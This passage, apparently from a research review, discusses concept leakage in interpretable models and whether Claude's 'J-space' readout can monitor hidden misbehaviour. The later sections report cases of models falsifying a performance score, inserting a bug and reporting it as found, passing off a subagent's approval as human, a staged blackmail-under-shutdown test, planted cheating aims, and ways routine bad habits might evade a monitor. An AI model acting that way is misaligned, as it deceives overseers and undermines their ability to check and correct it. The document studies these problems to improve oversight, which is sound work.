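Almudévar and colleagues measured this leakage directly. They left some properties off the concept list and estimated how much of the uncertainty about them the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. One task was to name the shape of an object in a simple artificial scene, and the list omitted the colours of the floor and wall. A standard concept layer still removed 18% of the uncertainty about those colours, and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which had no bearing on the answer.

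That model identified every shape correctly. Two designs that pass on only yes-or-no concepts were right about 30% of the time on the same task, because the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Most of the standard model's accuracy therefore depended on information missing from its concept labels.

### Do leakage scores predict what happens when someone intervenes?

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores by comparing them with a difference in accuracy. They trained a new second stage on the true concepts, measured its accuracy, and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own second stage after correcting every concept. A large gap means that the model's own second stage depended on something in its concept scores that the corrections erased.

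In one experiment, two models had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, and differed only in how much weight training had given to the concepts. Correcting every concept did not reduce one model's task accuracy but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal this difference, but both leakage scores were clearly higher for the model whose accuracy fell.

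Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and the gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict the gap precisely. Its weakest result was on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the study, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gap.

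Some failures don't show up in the gap. In the four-class example, correcting the concept cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, but the gap is zero because a new second stage trained on the true concept could also reach at most 50%. According to Parisini and colleagues, a poor response to correction proves leakage, but a good response does not rule it out.

Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector as well as a probability, are especially hard to test this way. As Parisini and colleagues increased the weight on concepts in training, both leakage scores fell for the displayed probabilities, but the vectors that the second stage uses contained more and more information about other concepts. In earlier work, removing up to 90% of the concepts from a bird classifier of this type left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

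The robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues shows how such a model can appear almost free of leakage. They used concepts that software had chosen or labelled, and measured how much accuracy the models lost when someone corrected those concepts. A label-free bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The concept embedding model lost at most 0.2 points on average. However, the procedure corrected only concepts that a model was uncertain about, which for the embedding model meant concepts for only about 5% of the robots. A model whose answers did not depend on its concepts would also lose no accuracy on this test, because corrections could not change those answers.

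A model can also store extra information without using it much. When the concept list left out some types of robot foot, Skirzyński and colleagues recovered the missing foot shape from the embedding model's vectors with 99% accuracy. Yet the model made little use of the foot shape in its answers. It had stored the shape in a different form from the one it had learned for familiar feet.

### Rounding, penalties and hierarchies

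Parisini and colleagues also found that leakage increased when training gave too little weight to the concepts, and when scores could carry more information than the concepts they stood for. An incomplete list of concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a second stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage only up to a point, beyond which some leakage remained and the models began to learn the task badly.

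Hard concepts limit the information each score can pass to the second stage by rounding it to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in their hard models, but they had also trained the two stages independently. Rounding may not prevent leakage when the stages are trained jointly. A model typically gets three of the 112 bird attributes wrong for one photograph, and there are 227,920 possible sets of three. If joint training made the errors follow a pattern, they could carry up to 17.8 bits, more than twice what is needed to identify the species. The original scores also keep the extra information, so rounding protects the second stage but not a person who reads those scores.

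Almudévar and colleagues' remedy is to remove the information from the scores themselves. Their model pulls each score towards a fixed target, +3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. Two photographs with the same true value for a concept should then get the same score, and any difference between their scores adds to the training loss. This approximates the condition they set for a concept variable, I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0. The table shows the percentage of uncertainty about unlisted, task-relevant properties that the concept layer removed, followed by the percentage accuracy on the task.

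| Model | Artificial scenes | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| With weak penalty | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| With strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The strong penalty removes the leakage completely on the artificial scenes, and accuracy falls to about what the listed concepts can support. On CIFAR-10 it barely reduces the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images. The weak penalty's result on the artificial scenes may worry an overseer more, because it shows that a small amount of leakage can determine nearly all of a model's answers. Measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape, which it could not have done from the listed concepts alone.

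Galliamov and colleagues use a different penalty. In their notation, C stands for the predicted concepts and Z for the image network's internal representation, and training maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

The last term limits how much the concepts reveal about the input, and β sets how strongly. On birds, this penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7%, and other designs improved too, though results on animal photographs were mixed. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage. But the penalty applies to all information about the input, including the information the concept is named for. The objective also rewards I(C; Y), which CTL counts as leakage once it exceeds what the true concepts provide, so the formula does not guarantee less leakage, though leakage may fall in practice.

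In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) add CTL itself to the training loss for models that combine text and images. They found that concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL, so they penalise only CTL and expect both to fall. They also make the final layer more flexible, so that the concept scores don't have to make up for an overly simple one.

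A penalty on each concept separately could miss a leak that the model splits between two concepts. Suppose the answer depends on an unlisted fact that is true half the time. The model slightly raises one concept's score in half of all cases, depending on some irrelevant detail of the image. It slightly raises a second concept's score when either the first score is raised or the fact is true, but not both. Neither score alone reveals anything extra about the answer, and the two changes are independent, so the leak adds nothing to CTL or ICL. But a second stage that compares the scores can recover the fact every time. Training could produce such a code without anyone designing it, because a penalty on CTL discourages simpler leaks but not this kind.

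Wang and Paschke try to limit leakage by arranging the classes in a tree. Their model might first classify an image as an animal or a vehicle, then classify animals as domestic or wild, using a small set of concepts at each step. Concepts about vehicles then have little influence on which animal the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 91.6% accuracy with about 7 effective concepts per class, while flat models used about 57 for similar accuracy.

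With random phrases, the tree's accuracy fell to 76.5%, compared with 89.2% for the flat model. The tree therefore leaks less, but its accuracy is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the tree scored 70.8% with real concepts and 64.9% with random ones. The tree limits leakage by giving each decision few concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave it four times as many random phrases, it did about as well as the flat model. The tree also doesn't make the individual scores accurate. In one example, it correctly identified a belted kingfisher partly because of "orange streaks" that were not in the picture.

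### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, and people are reluctant to give up much accuracy for interpretability. A useful model therefore needs information that its concepts leave out, and Espinosa Zarlenga wants to control where that information goes.

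The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C̄ᵢ be the part of concept i's representation that changes when a user edits the concept, and let R be everything in the representations that an edit leaves alone. The conditions are

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where Y is the correct answer, Ĉ stands for the concept representations, and the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency requires R to hold everything in the input that helps with the answer and that the listed concepts leave out. Localisation requires the editable part to supply what its own concept contributes to the answer. To encourage both, training adds the error that the model makes when every concept has its true value.

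Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 listed concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed variables. The model classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the side channel. It predicted the concepts about as well as the other model, and correcting those predictions improved its answers. The two models also gave similar weights to the concepts. Of the five variables with the largest weights for a species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both. Without the extra training loss, the average was 2.0.

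For prediction this is a convincing case. The model is much more accurate, and a user can still help it by supplying correct concepts.

The case is weaker for oversight. The side channel has 500 variables, and many small weights can add up to a large effect, so comparing the five largest weights does not show how much the side channel contributes. The difference in accuracy suggests that the side channel determines the answer for at least a quarter of the birds, and a person who reads the 22 concepts can't tell which ones.

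The paper replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts cannot fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. This seems to confuse explaining the correct answer with explaining the model's answer. If a model passes on only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts may not be enough to distinguish two similar species. But the model's answer depends only on them, so someone who has read them can work out what it will be, which they can't do if the model has a side channel.

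For an auditor, sufficiency may even be undesirable. Suppose a lender trains a model on past loan decisions that partly reflected applicants' ethnicity, and leaves ethnicity off the concept list. Any clues to ethnicity in the applications help predict those decisions, so a sufficient model must keep them in R, where nobody can read them. The model could then pass every test of accuracy and correction while discriminating. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. That defence is reasonable if the alternative is a completely opaque model, but it doesn't help someone who chose a concept bottleneck to rule out such shortcuts.

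### Corrections that make the answer worse

In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and several co-authors found that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections either. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a correction harmful if it increases the model's average error on the task.

Suppose, for example, that a knee has arthritis exactly when it has bone spurs, and that a model's bone-spur detector is wrong in a random 10% of cases. The side channel contains a flag that is on in exactly those cases, and the second stage reverses the detector's score whenever the flag is on. The model is always right, and it meets both conditions. The concept alone determines the answer, so the side channel adds no information to it, and the editable score supplies everything that the concept should. But when a radiologist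 corrects a wrong score, the flag stays on, so the second stage reverses the corrected score and the model misdiagnoses the knee.

Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. They also point out that people will rarely correct every concept. The extra loss in Espinosa Zarlenga's method trains the model only for the case where every concept is correct, so it doesn't prepare the model for a user who corrects only two. Correcting only some concepts can make the answer worse even without leakage. For example, if two mistaken concepts push the answer in opposite directions, correcting one means the other is no longer offset.

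To measure the problem, they trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

Their remedy adds a penalty whenever one more correction makes the error go up:

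max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was usually small. Before the new penalty, the worst increase along an order averaged 0.0054 in units of the training loss, whereas correcting everything in a model with neither extra loss caused an increase of 0.0198. The new penalty cut the worst increase to 0.0004. These figures are averages over many photographs, so the increase may have been much larger for some of them.

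The training and the tests both corrected randomly chosen concepts and always supplied the true value. A human overseer would probably correct the concepts that looked suspicious and would sometimes supply a wrong value. Both papers also measure leakage mainly by its effect on accuracy. A model whose answers never get worse after a correction may still base many of them on a side channel that nobody can read.

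### What lies outside Steerling's named concepts

Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts and residual are side channels by design. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model with unsupervised channels may rely on them so heavily that it is no better than one without concepts. They add that nobody yet has a general way to interpret such channels safely.

The named concepts and these two channels add up exactly to each word's score, so anyone with the model can calculate how much of the score comes from outside the named concepts. In the earlier invented example, where the model chose between "court" and "press", the unlabelled concept and the residual supplied 0.85 of the 3.40 points for "court" (25%) and 1.25 of the 2.00 points for "press" (about 63%). The model's choice depends on the difference between the two scores. "Court" led by 1.40 points, with the named concepts adding 1.80 to its lead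 and the other two channels taking away 0.40. The outside share therefore depends on the word, and averaging can hide large contributions because those with opposite signs can cancel out.

Madsen and colleagues report that as their models get larger, more of the prediction goes through concepts and less through the residual, which carries only a minority of it in Steerling-8B. This comparison seems to count unlabelled concepts together with named ones. Someone who monitors only the named concepts can read neither the unlabelled concepts nor the residual, so the share they cannot read is larger than the residual alone. Even a minority share may matter a good deal, as the results from the smaller model without a residual showed.

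A monitor that tracks only the labelled concepts would miss anything Steerling learned to represent without a label. Nearly all the labels are topics, so the model's aims and its opinion of the user are more likely to end up in the unlabelled concepts or the residual. For example, the monitor might show only "tax law" and "email" while an unlabelled concept made a misleading sentence more likely. Researchers could try to interpret the unlabelled concepts from examples, but that is the same kind of work as finding interpretable concepts in an ordinary model.

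The named concepts could leak too. Up to 32 of them are active at each position, and which 32 are active could carry about 364 bits, even without counting how strongly each is active. Choosing the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits. CTL would be hard to measure here because it requires reliable true values, and Steerling learned from noisy, incomplete labels.

Because the sum is exact, a monitor could calculate at every word how much of the highest-scoring word's lead over the next few came from outside the named concepts, and flag passages where that amount was unusually large. A person could then examine the unlabelled concepts in those passages, where the named concepts fail to explain the output. The monitor would not detect leakage inside the named activations, because that leakage is included in the named concepts' share of the sum.

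## Computation that goes around the J-space

The J-space accounts for no more than about 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. This figure doesn't measure how much of the computation bypasses the J-space, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore split concept representations into two parts and tested each separately.

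### Splitting a concept in two

Their first test covered concepts that Claude reports. To represent a concept without using the J-lens, they gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then found a combination of 16 J-lens vectors that came close to the result:

concept vector = J-space part + rest

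The J-space part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Variance scales with the square of length, so the rest was nearly four times as long as the J-space part.

The team then repeated the experiment in which Claude thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. This time they swapped one item for another along only one part of the concept vectors and counted how often the new item reached Claude's top five answers.

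The second test used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. To represent an intermediate such as China, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. The J-space part used 25 vectors and typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance. A swap succeeded if the answer that fit the new intermediate became the model's top answer.

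| What the researchers swapped | Reported item in top five (%) | Two-hop answer in first place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part | 59 | 61 |
| The rest | 5 | 28 |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

In the first test, the team rescaled all the edits to the same size. The rest of a real activation is much longer than its J-space part, so rescaling could understate the influence of the rest. But the team also injected each part as an "implanted thought" for Claude to detect, and the rest produced few correct reports even at several times the strength. So the J-space part seems to matter far more for verbal report than its size suggests. The difference is smaller for two-step reasoning, and the 28% needs explaining.

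### What the clamp proves

The rest might influence the answer directly, or later layers might detect the new concept in it and write that concept into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To find out which, the researchers recorded the concept's J-space coordinates during an unedited run and held them at those values while swapping the rest. With the coordinates clamped, the swap succeeded on about 5 of the 90 questions, down from about 25. Most of the effect of editing the rest had therefore gone through the J-space.

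The clamp doesn't prove that the rest has no separate route to the answer. Suppose the original intermediate is China and the researchers write France into the rest. The clamp keeps China in the J-space, so the later layers receive both countries, and the answer usually matches China. The rest could still have a route that influences the answer less than the J-space does when the two hold different countries. To rule that out, someone would have to test whether the rest can affect the answer when the J-space holds no country.

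The clamp also held only the vectors in the concept's J-space part and the vector for its name. Some of the remaining 6% might have travelled through other J-lens vectors, so the true bypass on these questions may be even smaller. Both tests used tasks that require Claude to name something or work with something it could name, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of tasks.

### Skills that don't need the J-space

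Claude can use the same fact with or without the J-space, depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave it eight passages without stating their language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the accompanying question. When asked to name the language, Claude then answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

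The article *J-Space* interprets this as two routes for the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one. That is probably right, but the swap covered only the question, so Claude could still have used the J-space at the passage's tokens.

A second experiment closes this gap by editing every position. Claude read eleven passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. When it continued a passage, it broke lines at roughly the right column, although almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the team asked for the length of a line in one passage, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the readout. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When the team asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

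So Claude must have some representation of line length outside the J-space, and it copies the information in when a question calls for it. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, including those where the swap had no effect, so a word that a monitor sees there may not be driving the behaviour. A monitor could also miss information that does drive behaviour, since line length did so without appearing in the readout.

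Grammar gives similar results. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage about past events, it chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. It did appear when Claude was asked when the events happened. The team also built detectors for properties such as tense and programming language, using activations with the J-space part removed. A past-tense sentence moved the tense detector by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Conversely, telling Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python put "python" in the readout but barely moved the detector for real Python code.

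Even a calculation that uses the J-space may happen partly outside it. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the team traced how J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 influenced one another. The sum 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the vector for 4 or 17 with another number's had essentially no effect. The multiplication was easier to see, since a "doubled" vector fed into 42, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. An overseer reading the J-space would see most of the intermediate results here but only some of the operations that produced them.

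Much of what is outside the J-space is probably of little interest to an overseer. Gurnee and colleagues took features from a sparse autoencoder and measured how closely each matched a few J-lens vectors. Excluding features that just push the model towards its next word, at most about 15% matched well. Those that matched poorly mainly did bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

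### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

The team also suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the procedure wouldn't just stop the model from giving its answer. They used three versions, from light to heavy, that covered different ranges of layers.

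| Effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact | Two-hop questions, analogies, Caesar ciphers, summaries, trivia questions, translation, sonnets |
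| Much less loss with written steps than without | School maths problems, which the team tested both ways |

Performance on the maths problems drops less when the model writes out its steps, because it no longer has to carry every intermediate result internally. Once it has written "21", it can read the number back as input and only has to double it. The two readable channels can therefore partly substitute for each other, and an overseer who can't find a step in the J-space may find it in the chain of thought.

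Removing the J-space changed most predictions on ordinary text far less than it changed answers to two-hop questions. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, Claude wrote a fluent continuation that would have suited many other contexts.

The results are more mixed than the summary in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". For example, Claude could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions but not trivia questions, perhaps because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and suggest that this could even define the word. But they acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task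 will be automatic, so an overseer can't use the definition to identify such tasks in advance.

A task whose score stays high may still use the J-space to some extent, because the treatment removes only ten of the roughly 25 J-lens vectors that are typically active. The treatment also spares the most likely next tokens, which may favour tasks with one-word answers. Nanda adds that removing a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept, because the vector is a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses. The line-length experiment is therefore better evidence of a bypass than the scores that stayed high.

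The effect of removing a concept also depends on the layer. In one experiment, 63 prompts each implied something without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. After "France" was removed from the earlier part of the J-space's band, Claude could still name the country. But when asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it was about five times as likely to say France as it was without the removal. Claude apparently needed the concept to avoid it. An overseer who deletes a concept to prevent a behaviour might therefore make that behaviour more likely.

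### Habits that a monitor might miss

A monitor that reads the J-space should do best on misbehaviour that the model has to work out, such as fitting a lie to what a particular user already knows. It may do much worse on misbehaviour that training has made routine. If training had repeatedly rewarded a model for leaving a certain security check out of its code, the model might come to omit the check with nothing appearing in the readout, as happens when Claude breaks a line at the right column. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently reinforced bad habit might not show up in the lens, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

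The commentary *no space like j space* goes further and argues that the J-lens exposed deliberately misaligned models only because their bad behaviour had not yet become automatic, and that more practice would probably make it so. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the line-break example, but practice alone may not be enough. Claude has presumably practised translation a great deal, yet its translation still depended on the J-space. In one of the misaligned models, reinforcing the cheating made words like "fake" more prominent in the readout, although much longer training could have a different effect.

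Computation may bypass the J-space when the same response works every time. Leaving out a security check requires little adaptation, but hiding the omission from a new reviewer might require a lot. If so, the cover-up could appear in the J-space even if the omission didn't. But an overseer couldn't count on a cover-up, since a model with a fixed bad habit might have no reason to hide it.

### Content that the lens fails to read

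Some things are missing from the readout because the J-lens can't read them, though a better instrument might. The clearest example is a word longer than one token. On a question whose hidden intermediate was "photosynthesis", the closest the J-lens came was "phot".

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stopped just before the word would naturally appear. The team averaged the activations at those points and used the averages to find a direction that distinguishes that word from the others. This lens ranked "photosynthesis" near the top. Swapping its direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while swapping the first fragments of the names did not. The model therefore did represent the missing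 names in a form it could use. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the final answer, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

In the early layers, it is harder to tell a bad reading from an absence of content. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes the lens's failures there to the curvature of the functions it approximates with a linear map, and to activations that don't follow a Gaussian distribution. By this account, the lens itself causes at least part of the noise. Blank and colleagues changed how the lens traces effects backwards through the layers, and report more faithful readings in the early ones. Neither result shows how much content the early layers hold that the model could report.

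Averaging also hides some directions at every depth. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a result by Ostrow and colleagues, who found that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score for "refuse" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. Its average effect is

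½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0

so the lens would not connect it with "refuse" at all, although it matters every time. One could call this a fault in the lens, but it is also what Nanda would expect of information that only a few specialised circuits use, which has no need of a shared direction.

The readout also doesn't show who is doing what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that information is in the J-space but missing from the readout, or is somewhere else. They gave three open models (12 to 27 billion parameters) sentences in which one person acted on another. They varied the roles, word order and grammatical construction so that a probe could not identify the actor just from who came first.

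A simple probe identified the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but it did worse on the J-space part than on a random subspace of the same size. The study also used more flexible probes to check whether the failure came from the probe being too simple. Removing the ten most active lens directions did no particular damage to two of the three models' ability to track who did what, but it did damage that ability in the third, Gemma-3-27B-IT. That model is larger than the other Gemma model in the study and is also instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether size or tuning made the difference.

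In at least two of these models, the roles seem more likely to bypass the J-space than to be there without the lens showing them, since they are in the stream but hardly in the J-space. A different lens might still find them in whatever working memory the J-space approximates. For now, a monitor that uses the J-lens could raise the same alarm whether a model is planning a deception or has noticed a user attempting one.

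### Compared with a side channel that someone built

Steerling-8B's designers built its side channels, the residual and the unlabelled concepts, so they can calculate exactly how much of each word's score came from them, even if they can't read either. The J-space has no such built-in boundary. Whatever a short combination of J-lens vectors fails to reproduce counts as outside it, and this changes with the lens and the number of vectors allowed. For example, a lens with a larger vocabulary would move some of it inside.

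The finders can make a rough version of the same calculation for one prompt at a time. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the arithmetic problem, they grouped everything outside the J-space into unnamed "remainder" nodes. In such graphs, most of the influence on the output passes through those nodes, whereas Steerling's residual accounts for only a minority of its predictions. But the comparison is uneven, because Steerling's sum covers only the last step, from the final vector to a word, while the graph covers the layers where the model works out its answer.

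A designer can also narrow a side channel, or remove it and accept some loss of accuracy. Nobody can close off the rest of Claude's residual stream, because the model needs it to write a grammatical sentence. Researchers instead have to check one behaviour at a time, by editing the J-space and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This is practical for line breaks, which they can produce whenever they like, but to check a hidden bad habit they would first need an example of it.

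## What each kind of readout has caught and missed

Researchers can get examples of hidden misbehaviour by staging a situation that tempts a model, by revisiting transcripts in which a model misbehaved, or by training a model to have a bad goal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readings from all three kinds of example. The readings often contained words that fitted what the model was doing but were missing from its reply. However, the researchers usually knew what they were looking for, so it is unclear how much an auditor without that knowledge would have found.

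### A blackmail test that the model recognised

In the staged situation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers read the J-lens before Claude had written anything. The words "leverage" and "scandal" appeared as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Early in the prompt, the readout also contained "fake" and "fictional".

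The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt. To test whether this depended on the model recognising the test, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "simulation" and "mock", from the readouts on those prompts and removed the matching directions from the model's activations. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%). In most of the others it still refused, typically on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whether or not the situation is real.

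An overseer could have learned much of this from the written reasoning, which described the scenario as a test in 71% of the unedited runs. The J-lens showed the model's suspicion earlier and, more importantly, gave the researchers specific representations to remove. The results after removal suggest that a perfect score on this test overstates how well the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

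In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda notes that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words like "test", which may confound the result. The share of runs in which it wrote such words fell to 3%. A model that hasn't written that it is being tested may reason differently afterwards, whatever it represents internally. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If each of those runs had a 7% chance of blackmail, the probability of seeing none would be about 2%, although runs that share a prompt are not fully independent. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would help show how much of the change came simply from disturbing the model.

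### Looking for the same suspicion in other transcripts

The team also used the J-lens as a simple detector of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout, minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. When the team rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

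The detector was worse at separating tests from real use. Of sixteen evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, twelve scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and only ten scored higher than Anthropic's internal conversations. Role-play is one likely source of error. When Claude plays a character, "fictional" often appears in the readout as its turn begins, so a detector that counts this word could wrongly flag role-play as suspicion of a test.

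The team checked the J-lens score against natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. A randomly chosen flagged position had a higher J-lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. The two methods agree fairly well, but cases this rare are hard to monitor for. A threshold on the score could realistically catch 80% of the flagged positions while wrongly picking out 25% of the others. It would then raise about 158 correct alarms and 23,450 false ones, so only about one alarm in 150 would be correct. Some of the apparent false alarms might be real cases that the autoencoders missed.

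### Falsified scores and ignored search results

Other cases come from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but instead edited the file that held the score. "Realistic" appeared in the readout during the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think this probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. "Manipulation" appeared as the model wrote the false values.

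Anyone who checked the model's actions would have seen the edit without a lens. The readout adds evidence about whether the model was cheating or had misunderstood the task. It suggests cheating, but both words have innocent uses. Programmers call ordinary editing "data manipulation", and someone filling in placeholder numbers might want them to be realistic.

Another case is harder to explain innocently. After failing to find a bug in some code, Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In a third case, the model had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as a person's. The readout contained "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message.

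Nanda regards these cases as only circumstantial evidence that the J-lens could monitor for hidden deception, and suspects that such a monitor would raise many false alarms. An example from Opus 4.5 impressed him more. The model had searched for news about interpretability research, and an auditing agent had returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The readout inside the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "prompt", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, planted text meant to manipulate it. From the transcript alone, the model's report looks like a strange mistake, and Nanda writes that he would not have thought of the prompt injection explanation, which an investigator could then test.

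### Models with a planted aim

For a harder test, Gurnee and colleagues used models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The first was a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee's team compared four of its checkpoints, or saved stages of training, on 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The team made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the J-lens's top ten words at that point, across the layers where the lens works.

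| Checkpoint | Deception words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training only | Almost none |
| After training on invented documents about ways to cheat at coding | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat | Most |
| After safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour | Fewer, but still well above the first checkpoint |

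In one example, the user wanted a program to check credit card numbers, and nothing in the request suggested cheating. Anthropic concludes that the model's malicious goal "was evident in the J-space" even when the model wasn't acting on it. The second row of the table makes this less certain. It covers a stage when the model had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for cheating. The documents may have made the model inclined to cheat, or may just have made it associate coding with fraud, and the words in the readout look much the same in either case.

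The result also depended on where the researchers looked. The signal was weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens of a reply the model wrote freely. On requests that had nothing to do with code, it was absent at every checkpoint. This fits the model's misbehaviour, which was specific to coding, but an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the signal. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this test because he suspects that this kind of broad misalignment leaves a strong signal that other methods could easily find too.

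Marks and colleagues gave the second model a more specific hidden aim. They trained it to believe that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain fixed biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this from users. Gurnee and colleagues gave it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about itself. In all three groups, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the reply. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the aim. The older logit lens showed neither word even for the model that had the aim.

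Nanda is very impressed by this result, because finding the aim had originally taken many researchers a while. But he cautions that training a model on a narrow subject can make it think about that subject all the time, so a planted aim may be much easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. The readout also revealed the aim only in part. Most of the top words, such as "assistant" and "chat", merely describe the model, and "reward" and "bias" do not identify whose biases the model was trying to satisfy.

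### What a blind test would require

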